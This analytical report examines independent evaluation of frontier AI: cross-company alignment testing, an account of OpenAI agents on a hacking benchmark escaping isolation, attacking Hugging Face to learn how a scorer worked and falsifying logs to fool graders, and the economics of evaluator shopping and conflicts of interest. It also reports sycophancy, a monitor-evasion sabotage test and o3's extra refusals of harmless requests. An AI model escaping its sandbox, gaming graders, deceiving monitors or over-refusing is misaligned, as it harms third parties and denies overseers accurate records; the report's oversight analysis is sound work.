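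OpenAI also had a commercial reason to find out what had held its model back, because a low score on a prestigious benchmark is embarrassing. A developer has no such reason when its model scores low on a test of bioweapons knowledge, since that result is good news for the developer. An outside evaluator may therefore have to search for problems like the two missing settings itself. The higher score matters more for judging danger, because a capable attacker would presumably not choose the weaker harness.

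### Rivals as evaluators

In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their in-house tests on the other's models. The models were already public, and each company relaxed some of the filters around its own models so that the other could finish its tests. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and ran the same tests on its own Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. All of these models are now old, so the exercise is useful mainly for its method.

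Anthropic's most labour-intensive test used a Claude-based agent to invent scenarios and hold long conversations with the model being tested. A Claude model then scored the roughly 1,250 conversations, and researchers reviewed results by hand. Anthropic also used hand-built scenarios, including one designed to elicit blackmail, and a test of whether a model can complete a harmful side task without a monitor detecting it.

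Bowman and colleagues found no egregious misalignment in any model from either company. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped with clearly harmful requests more readily than the Claude models did, and every model except o3 showed some sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). o3 matched or beat Anthropic's best public models on most tests, but it refused harmless requests more often. VentureBeat reports that both companies found reasoning models, including o3, o4-mini and Claude 4, resistant to jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's restrictions) and GPT-4.1 easier to misuse.

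That agreement is some evidence that the difference between the models was real, because the companies had built their tests separately. But when Anthropic ran a second auditing agent, which tended to hold many short conversations rather than a few long ones, o3 no longer did better than the Claude models. Anthropic's report also contains support for ranking o4-mini either above or below Claude. Its summary rates o4-mini as at least as well aligned overall, but in the first agent's results o4-mini did worse on many measures, including cooperation with misuse.

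The exercise also showed that rivals are at a practical disadvantage as evaluators because each knows its own models best. Anthropic tested OpenAI's models with a text-only harness it had built and optimised for Claude. GPT-4o and o3 made clear tool-use errors in about 6% of transcripts, most often by announcing that they would use a tool and then stopping. Anthropic left out o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model at the time, because it didn't work with Anthropic's tools.

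Anthropic's software also did not preserve hidden reasoning between turns, the same limitation that later lowered Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 so much. In the sabotage test, Claude models completed the harmful task unnoticed much more often than OpenAI's models did. Bowman and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the unsuitable harness, so the result does not by itself show that Claude models are more dangerous. They advise against precise numerical comparisons between the companies' models.

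Anthropic used Claude both to question the models and to judge them, so the shared biases of AI judges apply here too. The judge usually did not know which model it was scoring, but this only prevents it from knowingly favouring one. Anthropic also designed its blackmail scenarios around known problems in Claude. Another company's models may have different problems, which those scenarios would miss.

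Companies that test each other's models have a commercial reason to grade harshly, but also a reason to be gentle, because their own models are being graded in return. Anthropic's praise for OpenAI's o3 is more credible because it ran against Anthropic's commercial interest. The two companies exchanged results before publication to reduce misunderstandings about how to use each other's models. That probably prevented some errors, but it also let each company respond to criticism before anyone else saw it.

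The findings came too late to affect any release. OpenAI had launched GPT-5 by the time the reports appeared, and neither company had tested it in the exercise. The arrangement was also fragile. Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* says that Anthropic soon revoked the special access in a dispute over terms of use. Bowman and colleagues expected such exercises to remain a small part of their work because they take so much effort. They thought that publishing tests for others to run would often be easier to scale, though a published test also becomes another tool that evaluators share.

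### Two accounts of the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but some found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet, and from 11 to 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. This was the first public warning. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July.

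OpenAI and the outside investigators, Wijk and colleagues, published their findings on 26 August. OpenAI could examine its own infrastructure, security alerts and training runs, and its report goes back to May. Wijk and colleagues worked on OpenAI's premises for six days over three visits, spoke with nine of its researchers, and answered seven agreed questions about the agents' behaviour. OpenAI limited their investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. They could not query the internal research model that had led the attack, and they had to request data instead of searching OpenAI's systems. The agreement also excluded the model's training, the effectiveness of safeguards and OpenAI's own investigation.

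The two accounts agree on several points. Both attribute most of the attack to the internal model and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol. Both conclude that impossible tasks drove agents to cheat, and both found many attempts to fool automated graders but little effort to deceive human reviewers. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from two separate investigations, because OpenAI supplied the transcripts the outsiders used and drew on their work in its own report.

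The figures on impossible tasks differ. OpenAI found that no model had produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the agents' improvised message board came from this group. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by the benchmark's creators that 30–40% of the target programs were impossible to exploit in the intended way. Both the 22% and the 30–40% figures can be right if models sometimes reached a correct answer by an unintended route.

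#### Why the agents attacked

The accounts differ most on motive. In July, before either report appeared, Fortune (2026) wrote that the agents had been looking in Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the benchmark. OpenAI's report similarly describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out how to generate the answers within hours of starting to communicate. On this account, the agents thought the scorer might reject answers obtained in the wrong way, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it.

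The outsiders' evidence supports their version, but not decisively. They had AI models label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer, but 89 also showed interest in solutions or in other agents' records. When the models picked one primary motive for each agent, they chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%, so OpenAI's explanation is more incomplete than wrong. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check the labels carefully, and they consider the motives hard to separate.

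A developer can respond to stolen answers by protecting the answers. Agents that disguise how they got the answers pose a more serious problem, because a developer also uses records of what its models did to supervise them. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had not implemented the check that the agents were trying to evade, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed.

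The reports also seem to conflict about whether the agents succeeded in falsifying those records. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately see. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 successful cases, in roughly 7% of the transcripts they reviewed, all small in scale and easy to spot. They may be referring to different logs or using different standards of success. The outside evaluators could not resolve the conflict because they did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to check its claims.

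#### What six days added

The outsiders counted about 1,200 agents on the message board and about 700 that took part in the attack. They also searched for agents that had considered warning a human and found between three and six, none of which had done so. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's report omitted the prompt it had given the agents. Wijk and colleagues did not print the prompt either, but they established that the instructions had clearly limited agents to one specified vulnerability. That makes it much harder to explain the attack as a misunderstanding of the task.

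Their most useful contribution may have been to check whether they had seen enough. On the first visit, OpenAI gave them about 80 transcripts, and then about 200 more, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the second visit, they took a random sample of the agents' messages and tried to identify each author. They succeeded for only three of the 15 messages related to the attack. OpenAI repeated the check on around 300 messages and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

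OpenAI then invited the investigators back and supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The investigators traced 93 of 100 sampled messages to the exact action that produced them, and linked six more to an agent. They learned only from this fuller set that some agents had succeeded in falsifying records. If they had stopped after the first visit, or trusted the original selection, they would have published a nominally independent account that missed one of the most worrying findings.

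The investigation still had weaknesses. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave most of the reading to AI agents, and they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent's conduct was plainly malicious and deceptive. Wijk and colleagues did not catch Sol lying, but they were not confident they would have noticed. A second team could have repeated part of the analysis with another company's model, if OpenAI had allowed its data to go to a competitor's model.

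### How far the record bears on reliability

In none of these cases did two evaluators separately answer the same question with a known correct answer to check them against. OpenAI's repeat of the message check came closest to a planned replication, but it tested whether a dataset was complete rather than how dangerous a model was. These cases therefore can't be used to estimate r or how often a second evaluator catches what the first one misses.

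Readers have reason to be careful with differences between evaluators' numbers, because METR's estimate for Sol rose more than twentyfold without any new runs. Two evaluators could publish figures that far apart and hold the same view of the model. They could also publish matching figures for unrelated reasons, if one used a stronger harness and the other scored cheating more generously.

Events soon tested one of the outside judgements. In its evaluation of Sol, dated 26 June, METR praised OpenAI's extensive monitoring of models in internal use, and took the misbehaviour that OpenAI had detected and reported as a reassuring sign that the company could catch catastrophic misalignment. On 27 June, according to OpenAI, its responders linked suspicious activity to agents using an improvised message board, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation. In July, OpenAI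 did not discover that its own agents were responsible for the attack on Hugging Face until a week after the attack had ended.

This does not refute METR's judgement about Sol, which played only a small part in the attack. METR had also warned that an ordinary pre-release evaluation, without deep access to internal systems, cannot validate a developer's monitoring. But METR had to judge OpenAI's monitoring by its own tests and the incidents that OpenAI had caught and chosen to share. A second evaluator given the same incidents would probably have been reassured too.

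## When the developer chooses the evaluator and the report

METR formed its view of OpenAI's monitoring partly from incidents that OpenAI had chosen to share. A developer that works with several evaluators can similarly publish the most favourable report and keep the rest private. It can also hire the evaluator it expects to be most lenient. Both practices are forms of rating shopping, a term from the credit rating industry, where the company that issues a bond usually pays for its rating.

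There seems to be no documented case of an AI developer burying an unfavourable evaluation in this way, but outsiders would have trouble noticing one because a developer can commission an evaluation without announcing it.

### Choosing among honest reports

Suppose a system's true risk score is 60, and the developer has promised not to release anything that scores above 50. Every evaluator is honest, and each report has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10 points. A single report clears the system only if its score is at least 10 points too low, which happens 15.9% of the time. The chance that at least one report clears the system rises to 40.4% if the developer commissions three reports and 57.8% if it commissions five. The developer can then publish a report that is wrong even though an honest, competent evaluator wrote it.

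| Reports commissioned | Chance that at least one clears the system | Average lowest score | Typical error of the lowest score, after correction | Typical error of the average of all reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 60 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 40.4% | 51.5 | 7.5 | 5.8 |
| 5 | 57.8% | 48.4 | 6.7 | 4.5 |

A reader who knows that the developer commissioned five reports and published the lowest can correct for the selection by adding 11.6 points, the average amount by which the lowest of five falls below the true score. Her estimate is then typically off by 6.7 points, compared with 4.5 points if she could average all five reports and 10 points for a single report. A regulator who knows how many reports the developer commissioned can tighten the limit instead. Requiring the lowest of five to be below 41.7 would bring the system's chance of a wrongful clearance back to 15.9%.

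A reader who doesn't know how many reports a developer commissioned can't correct for the developer publishing only the lowest score. Suppose the published score is 48. Her best estimate of the risk should be 48 if that was the only report, about 56.5 if it was the lowest of three, and about 59.6 if it was the lowest of five, but the published report is identical in all three cases. Discounting every developer's report equally would be too harsh on a company that commissioned one report and too generous to one that commissioned ten.

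Shopping for a favorable evaluator works only if evaluators disagree. If the errors of the five evaluators had a correlation of 0.5, the lowest score would average 51.8 instead of 48.4, and the developer would gain less from choosing. A developer who wants to hide something can therefore exploit the same differences between evaluators that make a second evaluation useful to readers.

Developers could exploit the many disagreements in AI evaluation. METR scored GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating in three ways, which gave time horizons from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, and published all the results. If three evaluators had each used a different one of these methods, a developer that wanted to look safe could have published only the 11.3-hour result.

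Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) modelled this kind of selection in *Ratings shopping and asset complexity*. In their model, companies selling an asset obtain several ratings and disclose only the most favourable before the auction. Every agency's estimate is unbiased. Agencies nearly agree about simple assets, so sellers gain little by choosing among ratings. Agencies disagree more about complex assets, and the published ratings are still too favourable on average. Adding agencies makes this bias worse because sellers have more ratings to choose from.

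Skreta and Veldkamp built the model to explain why inflated ratings became a problem only in the 2000s. Issuers had been paying for their own ratings since the 1970s, so payment alone could not easily explain the timing. They suggest that growing complexity triggered the problem. Their key assumption is that buyers take a published rating at face value and do not correct for the ratings they never saw. Readers of AI evaluations may be more suspicious, but suspicion does not help them much if they can't find out how many reports exist.

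### When evaluators can be lenient

An evaluator that depends on developers for income may adjust its findings to suit them. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2012) combines this conflict of interest with shopping. In its model, an investment is equally likely to be good or bad. A rating agency sets its fee, receives an imperfect signal of the investment's quality, and shows the issuer a proposed rating. The issuer pays only if it wants the rating published. An agency that inflates a rating risks its reputation if the investment later defaults.

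Investors are either sophisticated, and allow for the agency's incentives, or trusting, and believe the rating. A trusting investor need not be foolish. Bolton and colleagues give the example of a pension fund manager whose pay barely depends on how the investment turns out. An official who needs an evaluator's report on file before buying an AI system could be in a similar position.

In the 2010 version of the paper, a market with two agencies is less efficient than one with a single agency under a broad range of conditions. Efficiency here means that money goes to investments worth funding, which is related to information quality but not the same. Two ratings could give investors more information, but the issuer also gets a second chance at a good rating and can buy only the favorable ones. When the economists extended the model to two periods, so that an agency's reputation depended on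 its future business, the single agency did better under all conditions.

The result depends heavily on investors trusting the ratings and on issuers paying for publication. Without these conditions, competition can have the opposite effect. In an earlier model by the same three economists, banks advised customers on the banks' own products, and competition made the advice more honest because each bank needed to distinguish itself. An issuer, by contrast, may buy ratings from both agencies, so the agencies do not always compete for a single sale.

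Bouvard and Levy (2018) reach a similar conclusion about certifiers that care about their reputation. Competition disciplines these certifiers when a seller can use only one, but it makes the harmful effects of reputation more likely when a seller can hold several certificates. OpenAI's use of four assessors at once resembles the second case, except that most of them study different questions, so OpenAI may have only one report on any given question.

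*Race to the Top* (Wang and Xu, 2015) presents a model in which competition makes ratings less accurate when issuers pay for publication, but reduces rating inflation when agencies can publish ratings that issuers did not ask for. An AI evaluator can publish an unsolicited test of a model that is already on sale, but not of an unreleased model or a developer's internal monitoring, which are often what a reader most needs to know about.

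Some of the predictions fit commercial AI evaluation well. Bolton and colleagues expect more inflation when a client is large or returns often, and a firm that evaluates frontier AI has only a handful of possible clients. They also expect more when an agency is unlikely to be caught. Catastrophes are rare, so an evaluator that understates the risk of one may never suffer for it.

### When rivalry brings out more information

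Other economic models favour competition. Lizzeri's *Information revelation and certification intermediaries* (1999) starts with a single certifier that can discover a product's quality and decides how much to tell buyers. In some markets, the certifier profits most by revealing only whether the product meets a minimum standard.

For example, suppose products are worth anything from 0 to 100, spread evenly, and only the sellers know what theirs is worth. The certifier certifies any product whose seller pays and reveals nothing else. Buyers pay 50, the average value, for a certified product and assume that an uncertified one is worthless, so every seller is willing to pay a fee of up to 50. If the certifier published exact values instead, its most profitable fee would still be 50, even if buyers still treated uncertified products as worthless. But sellers of products worth less than 50 wouldn't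 pay for certification, so the certifier's average income per product would fall from 50 to 25.

A rival can break this arrangement by offering the seller of a product worth 90 a certificate of its exact value for a fee of 10, which leaves the seller with 80 instead of nothing. Sellers of good products would leave the monopolist, and buyers would think less of those who stayed. Lizzeri shows that competition can, but need not, lead to full revelation. Certifiers in his model follow a disclosure rule they have committed to, whereas the agencies that Bolton and colleagues describe can say whatever they like at some risk to their reputation.

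Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), studied people who want to influence a decision and hold verifiable evidence, which they can withhold but not fake. A sophisticated decision-maker can get the truth even from one such party by assuming that anything withheld is unfavourable. To do this, she must know what the party could have disclosed. In the risk-score example, a reader who knows that four reports are missing can infer that none of them is better than the published one.

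A less sophisticated decision-maker may still reach the right decision if the parties' interests are opposed enough. Whenever she is about to make a mistake, some party who would lose from it has the evidence to correct her and a reason to produce it. The argument fails if the party who would lose lacks that evidence.

Matthew Gentzkow and Emir Kamenica gave a more general condition in *Competition in Persuasion* (2017). In their model, parties choose what evidence to generate as well as what to communicate, and the audience interprets it correctly. If each party can add any feasible evidence by itself, regardless of what the others do, competition cannot make the outcome less informative than collusion would, whatever the parties want. Without that condition, the first party may reveal less when a second arrives, and the second may be unable to make up the loss.

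| Model | Assumption that matters most | Does it hold for AI evaluation? |
|---|---|---|
| Skreta and Veldkamp | Readers do not correct for unpublished reports | Often, because they do not know how many there are |
| Bolton and colleagues | Evaluators earn money from reports that the client likes | Possibly for commercial firms; not for METR |
| Lizzeri | Buyers assume the worst about anything uncertified | Rarely: customers buy AI systems without independent certificates |
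| Milgrom and Roberts | Somebody with opposed interests holds the evidence | Seldom: rivals and critics lack internal records |
| Gentzkow and Kamenica | Each evaluator can produce any available evidence alone | No, if developers grant different access |

The theoretical models that favour competition assume that evaluators can obtain and publish evidence without the developer's help. When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's AI models in 2025, they had opposed commercial interests, but each could examine only models the other had already released. The case for competition is therefore stronger for released AI models, which anyone can test, than for unreleased ones. The pessimistic theoretical models mostly assume that developers can keep unfavourable reports secret, which they still can, and that readers do not see through the secrecy.

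Secrecy can do harm even if readers are clever. Bolton and colleagues cite a model of corporate governance ratings in which competition can reduce disclosure even though the agencies are truthful and investors are rational. Educating the readers of AI evaluations would help, but probably would not solve the problem alone.

### The "race to the bottom"

Before METR separated from the non-profit Alignment Research Center in 2023, it was a team there called ARC Evals, and there was not yet much of a market for evaluations. People in the AI safety community already worried that if governments required a certificate before a company could train or release a model, companies might choose the most lenient evaluator. Some people thought this unlikely because the few evaluators at the time shared a concern about catastrophic risk and developers seemed to want rigorous tests.

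A developer's choice of evaluator depends on what it wants from the evaluation. A company that wants to find dangerous flaws before they cause an expensive failure will pay for a thorough evaluator, just as companies pay hackers to break into their own systems. A company that wants a certificate to show customers, investors or a regulator may prefer a lenient one. Laws that require an evaluation without controlling who carries it out could therefore encourage developers to shop for a lenient evaluator.

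Competition to find flaws could push evaluators towards the wrong work, even when every developer wants to know the truth. An evaluator can impress clients with a long list of small, easily demonstrated problems. Another that spends months looking for a rare, catastrophic problem may find nothing, and the client cannot easily tell whether it was careful or lazy.

### Anthropic pays Accenture

Anthropic announced its agreement with Accenture on 18 September 2026. Embedded evaluators from Faculty, Accenture's AI business, will attack models to expose flaws, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. Spread evenly, Anthropic's share would be at least $200 million a year, compared with the $71 million in commitments that METR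 attracted in six months.

Anthropic does not consider direct payment ideal. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* quotes the company's view that in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources". Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation* reports that, until such funding exists, Anthropic plans to work with different evaluators under different funding arrangements. That seems a sensible experiment, because readers may learn whether paid evaluators report differently from unpaid ones, provided both answer some of the same questions.

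The two companies already had a large business relationship. Anthropic (2025) announced in December that the two were forming a joint business group and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, adds that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Accenture advises other businesses on using AI, so a damning report on Claude could hurt its own sales.

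On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter on what makes an embedded evaluator independent. Their minimum conditions rule out evaluators that developers own or govern, evaluators that do other significant business with developers, and payment that depends on the findings. Accenture seems to fail the second condition. Nothing in the announcement suggests that its pay depends on its findings, but a firm that hopes to renew a contract may feel some pressure anyway.

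Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, recall that Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron, the energy company whose accounts it audited, and ignored signs of fraud. Accenture's position differs somewhat from Arthur Andersen's because it is a major customer of Anthropic as well as a partner, so it has its own reasons to want the product to be safe. It is hard to tell from outside whether those reasons outweigh its interest in the product's reputation.

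ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Anthropic intends to work with other evaluators and Accenture with other developers. Other clients would make Accenture less dependent on Anthropic. Other evaluators would let readers compare findings, but would also let Anthropic turn to someone else if Accenture became too critical. Which effect is stronger depends largely on whether Anthropic can quietly reduce the role of an evaluator whose reports it dislikes. When the partnership was announced, there were no standards for how embedded evaluators should report their findings.

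Besides paying an evaluator for its work, a developer might offer to buy it. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire, one of its four assessors, for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire deserves credit for refusing, but the reported price shows how much an evaluator's owners could gain if it stays on good terms with a developer.

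### METR's money and its friends

METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest by refusing money from developers and their employees. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) lists Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, the Sijbrandij Foundation and Pew Charitable Trusts among its donors. However, METR still receives something of value from developers, because they let it use their models for free.

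Critics doubt that this makes METR independent. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has pointed to its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Some of METR's employees used to work at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that under the rules for accountants, METR would probably have to step aside from evaluating Anthropic. For example, an accountant who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would generally have a conflict of interest.

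The accusation about money is less direct. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* reports the writer Kevin Bass's claim that some of METR's funding ultimately comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and that Anthropic shares help to fund METR. Protos had not verified the claim. Moskovitz replied that his foundation holds all his Anthropic shares and that he does not personally benefit from them. Alexander Berger, who runs the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, wrote that the shares had not literally gone to his organisation.

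Even if Bass were right about every link, METR would gain from a rise in Anthropic's value only if a donor made richer by it then gave METR more, which is a much weaker incentive than a fee. Donors may also create the opposite bias. Infobae reports that several of METR's funders have links to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has spent heavily on studying the dangers of AI, and such donors might be more impressed by alarming findings than by reassuring ones. The social ties seem more worrying than the funding, because people may hesitate to embarrass their friends without realizing it.

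METR has contradicted Anthropic in public. After studying about 11 weeks of internal data in 2026, it estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier. According to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR concluded that Anthropic's public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". The finding was awkward for Anthropic, whose chief executive had just called for a slower pace. It is weaker evidence that METR would publish something commercially damaging, because investors preparing for Anthropic's stock market debut might have welcomed news of faster progress.

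Anthropic also redacted parts of the report, which limited how precisely METR could describe the acceleration. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and might help others go faster. A developer can therefore influence what readers learn from an evaluator it does not pay.

### Publishing every engagement

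Disclosure is the most direct remedy for selective publication. Developers could register each evaluation before it begins, naming the evaluator and the question, and later publish the result or explain why they cannot. In the risk-score example, the register alone would let a reader correct for selection. Publishing all five reports would let her average them and reduce the typical error from 6.7 points to 4.5.

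Evaluators can help by insisting, before they start, on the right to publish. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that a METR team of six may publish its assessments without Anthropic's approval, subject to limited redactions. Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI allows confidential information to be redacted, even if it is evidence for a conclusion, but does not allow redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it may report that OpenAI refused to confirm it.

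A register cannot reveal shopping that happens before anybody signs a contract. Suppose a developer knows that one evaluator's scores are on average 10 points too low, perhaps because the evaluator does little elicitation, and hires only that evaluator. The single report would clear the system with a true score of 60 half the time, more often than at least one of three unbiased reports would. The register would correctly list one engagement. Bolton and colleagues concede the same about mandatory disclosure of credit ratings, which deals with explicit shopping but not this implicit kind.

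Companies might also respond by commissioning fewer evaluations, or by asking for informal advice that never becomes a report. A rule could cover draft findings and oral briefings, but it would be hard to enforce. Some results, such as detailed instructions for making a weapon, should never become public. A register could still list the evaluations that produced them and give the overall verdict.

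### Letting somebody else choose

If a third party assigned the evaluator, the developer could not pick a lenient one, and the evaluator would have less reason to please the developer. The third party could also give the same question to two evaluators with different methods, which a developer has little reason to do if it wants a quick release. Economists have tested assignment in field experiments, including a well-known one with pollution auditors in India.

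If a body other than the developer assigns the evaluator, that body has to know which evaluators are competent, and developers would have a strong interest in influencing it. It would also have few evaluators to choose from, because only a small number of organisations can judge, for example, whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. Random selection among two or three candidates would still prevent a developer from choosing its evaluator, but it would do little for the quality of the evaluation if only one of them understood the subject.

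An evaluator that works with one company for a long time can become dependent on it or friendly with it. Koivula and Tlaie recommend that assessors who work with only one AI company rotate after a set period, as auditors of listed British companies must. A new evaluator may also notice what its predecessor missed. But it has to learn how the company's systems work, and may not notice at first what is missing from the data, as happened to the investigators of the Hugging Face attack.

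### Paying from a common pool

Changing when a fee is due can remove part of the conflict without a new institution. If a developer pays in advance, whatever the evaluator concludes, the evaluator no longer earns more from a favourable report. In the model by Bolton and colleagues, this ends the incentive to inflate ratings but leaves issuers free to shop for them, so Bolton and colleagues combine it with mandatory disclosure. They add that an agency with a guaranteed fee may put less effort into accuracy, and that its methods may need oversight. An advance fee also does not stop a developer from hiring a different evaluator next time.

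Koivula and Tlaie propose a common AI Assessment Fund that would choose and pay the assessors. Leading developers might each contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million a year at 2025 spending levels. An independent non-profit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society, which should ease antitrust concerns about competitors pooling resources. The fund would set conditions for assessors, such as good internal security and a record of finding flaws in models, and give them a protected channel for reporting interference.

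The proposal would separate each evaluator's findings from any one developer's money, but evaluators would still depend on the industry for funding. Developers might all prefer tests that are cheap, quick and unlikely to delay a release, and if contributions are voluntary, they can threaten to stop paying. Philanthropic contributions would dilute the developers' influence, and a compulsory levy would remove the threat. Government money would remove the industry's influence over payment more completely, but legislators can cut it, and the American institute's small budget suggests that they may not provide much.

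Paying evaluators from a pool also does not remove their other conflicts of interest. Former employees of AI companies may still own shares in them that they cannot yet sell, and current evaluators may hope for a job at a company they assess. The fund would need rules on both, but strict rules would exclude many of the people who understand frontier models best, and METR already struggles to hire.

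A single fund could also make evaluators more alike. Koivula and Tlaie want it to keep a set of approved methods that can change as the technology does. Every evaluator that needed the fund's money would have a reason to use those methods, and they could all miss the same problems. Reserving part of the budget for other methods would reduce this risk, though the results would be harder to compare.

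## What competing inspectors did in other industries

Credit rating agencies, garages that test car exhausts, pollution auditors and accountants have competed for clients for years, and economists have measured how the quality of their reports changed. Competition seems to have made some inspectors more lenient, but at least one new competitor was stricter than the firm it challenged.

### A third agency for corporate bonds

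A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay, on a scale from AAA down to D for default. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) long dominated American corporate bond ratings. Their smaller rival Fitch grew after a merger in 1997 and two acquisitions in 2000. In the median industry, Fitch's share of ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007.

Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others. In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) used this difference to test whether the two older agencies, S&P and Moody's, rated companies differently in the industries and years where Fitch's share was higher. They calculated that share from about 1.1 million bond ratings between 1995 and 2006. Their main tests account for lasting differences between industries and for changes that affected all industries in the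 same year.

S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings where Fitch had gained market share. Where Fitch's share was 14 percentage points higher (one standard deviation), the average company's rating was 0.19 steps higher, as if one company in five had moved up a step, such as from A− to A. When Becker and Milbourn followed the same companies over time and allowed for changes in their finances, the estimate fell to one company in nine, with weaker statistical support. Companies with more debt, which have the most to gain from a good rating, benefited more.

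As ratings rose, they also became less informative, so readers could not correct them simply by subtracting the increase. Ratings became less closely related to bond yields, the returns that investors demand, which are higher for riskier bonds. When Fitch's share rose from the 25th percentile to the 75th, this relationship weakened by about a third. Ratings also became worse at predicting default. Agencies divide companies into a safer "investment-grade" group and a riskier "speculative" group, and if ratings are useful, many more defaults should occur in the speculative group.

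| Fitch's share of ratings | Default rate of speculative companies, as a multiple of the investment-grade rate |
|---|---|
| 13.3% (25th percentile) | 7.7 |
| 22.5% (median) | 4.7 |
| 30.8% (75th percentile) | 2.2 |

Rating shopping probably does not explain these results. S&P and Moody's rate almost every taxable corporate bond sold to the American public, whether or not the issuer pays, so a company could not suppress a bad rating. The bonds that Fitch also rated had slightly lower ratings from S&P and Moody's. Companies disappointed by those ratings may have sought a third from Fitch, but this would have made the effect of competition look smaller than it was.

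Becker and Milbourn favour an explanation based on reputation. An agency has a reason to pay for careful work if its good name will bring in profitable business later. A new rival reduces those future profits, so a good name is worth less. If they are right, making developers publish every evaluation would not solve the whole problem, because S&P and Moody's became more lenient in a market where issuers could hide almost nothing.

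The main weakness of the study is that Fitch did not enter industries at random. For instance, it might have grown fastest where defaults were hard to predict, and ratings would have looked worse there anyway. Becker and Milbourn found no sign of this. Companies' accounts predicted default just as well where Fitch was strong, and Fitch's growth was unrelated to the demand for credit. They also predicted Fitch's share in each industry from its position in 1995, before most of its growth. This produced larger effects, but the estimates varied so much that Becker and Milbourn advise against drawing conclusions about the size of the effects. The default test covers only S&P's ratings and rests on fewer than 200 defaults.

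*Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) re-examined the result, controlling for unobserved differences between industries, and found no evidence that competition inflated ratings. Such differences could also affect the results on yields and defaults, since they use the same measure of competition. The Fitch study is therefore a serious reason to worry about competition, but its findings are not settled.

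Results for government debt are mixed too. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* covers 2000 to 2016 and finds that S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ones after a smaller agency, DBRS, did. DBRS itself seems to have been relatively lenient, so S&P and Moody's were not simply copying it. Stronger regulatory pressure weakened the tendency to inflate ratings to win business.

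### A second agency for insurers

Insurance companies also need ratings, because customers want to know that their insurer can pay future claims. For most of the twentieth century, A.M. Best was the only agency that rated American insurers' financial strength. S&P entered the market in the late 1980s. It had full ratings on only 25 property and liability insurers in 1992, but on more than 250 by the end of the 1990s.

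Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips (2012), in *Information Effect of Entry Into Credit Ratings Market*, compared the two agencies' standards between 1989 and 2000. To measure risk independently of both agencies, they used each insurer's regulatory accounts to estimate its chance of failing within a year. Their data included 217 insolvencies and more than 24,000 yearly observations of solvent insurers.

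From 1989 to 1998, the average insurer with an S&P rating had a 56% lower estimated chance of failure than the average insurer with an A.M. Best rating. Yet the two agencies' average ratings were very similar, so an insurer generally had to be safer to get the same grade from S&P. When both agencies rated an insurer, they agreed 57.7% of the time, while S&P gave the lower grade 38.3% of the time and the higher grade 4.0% of the time.

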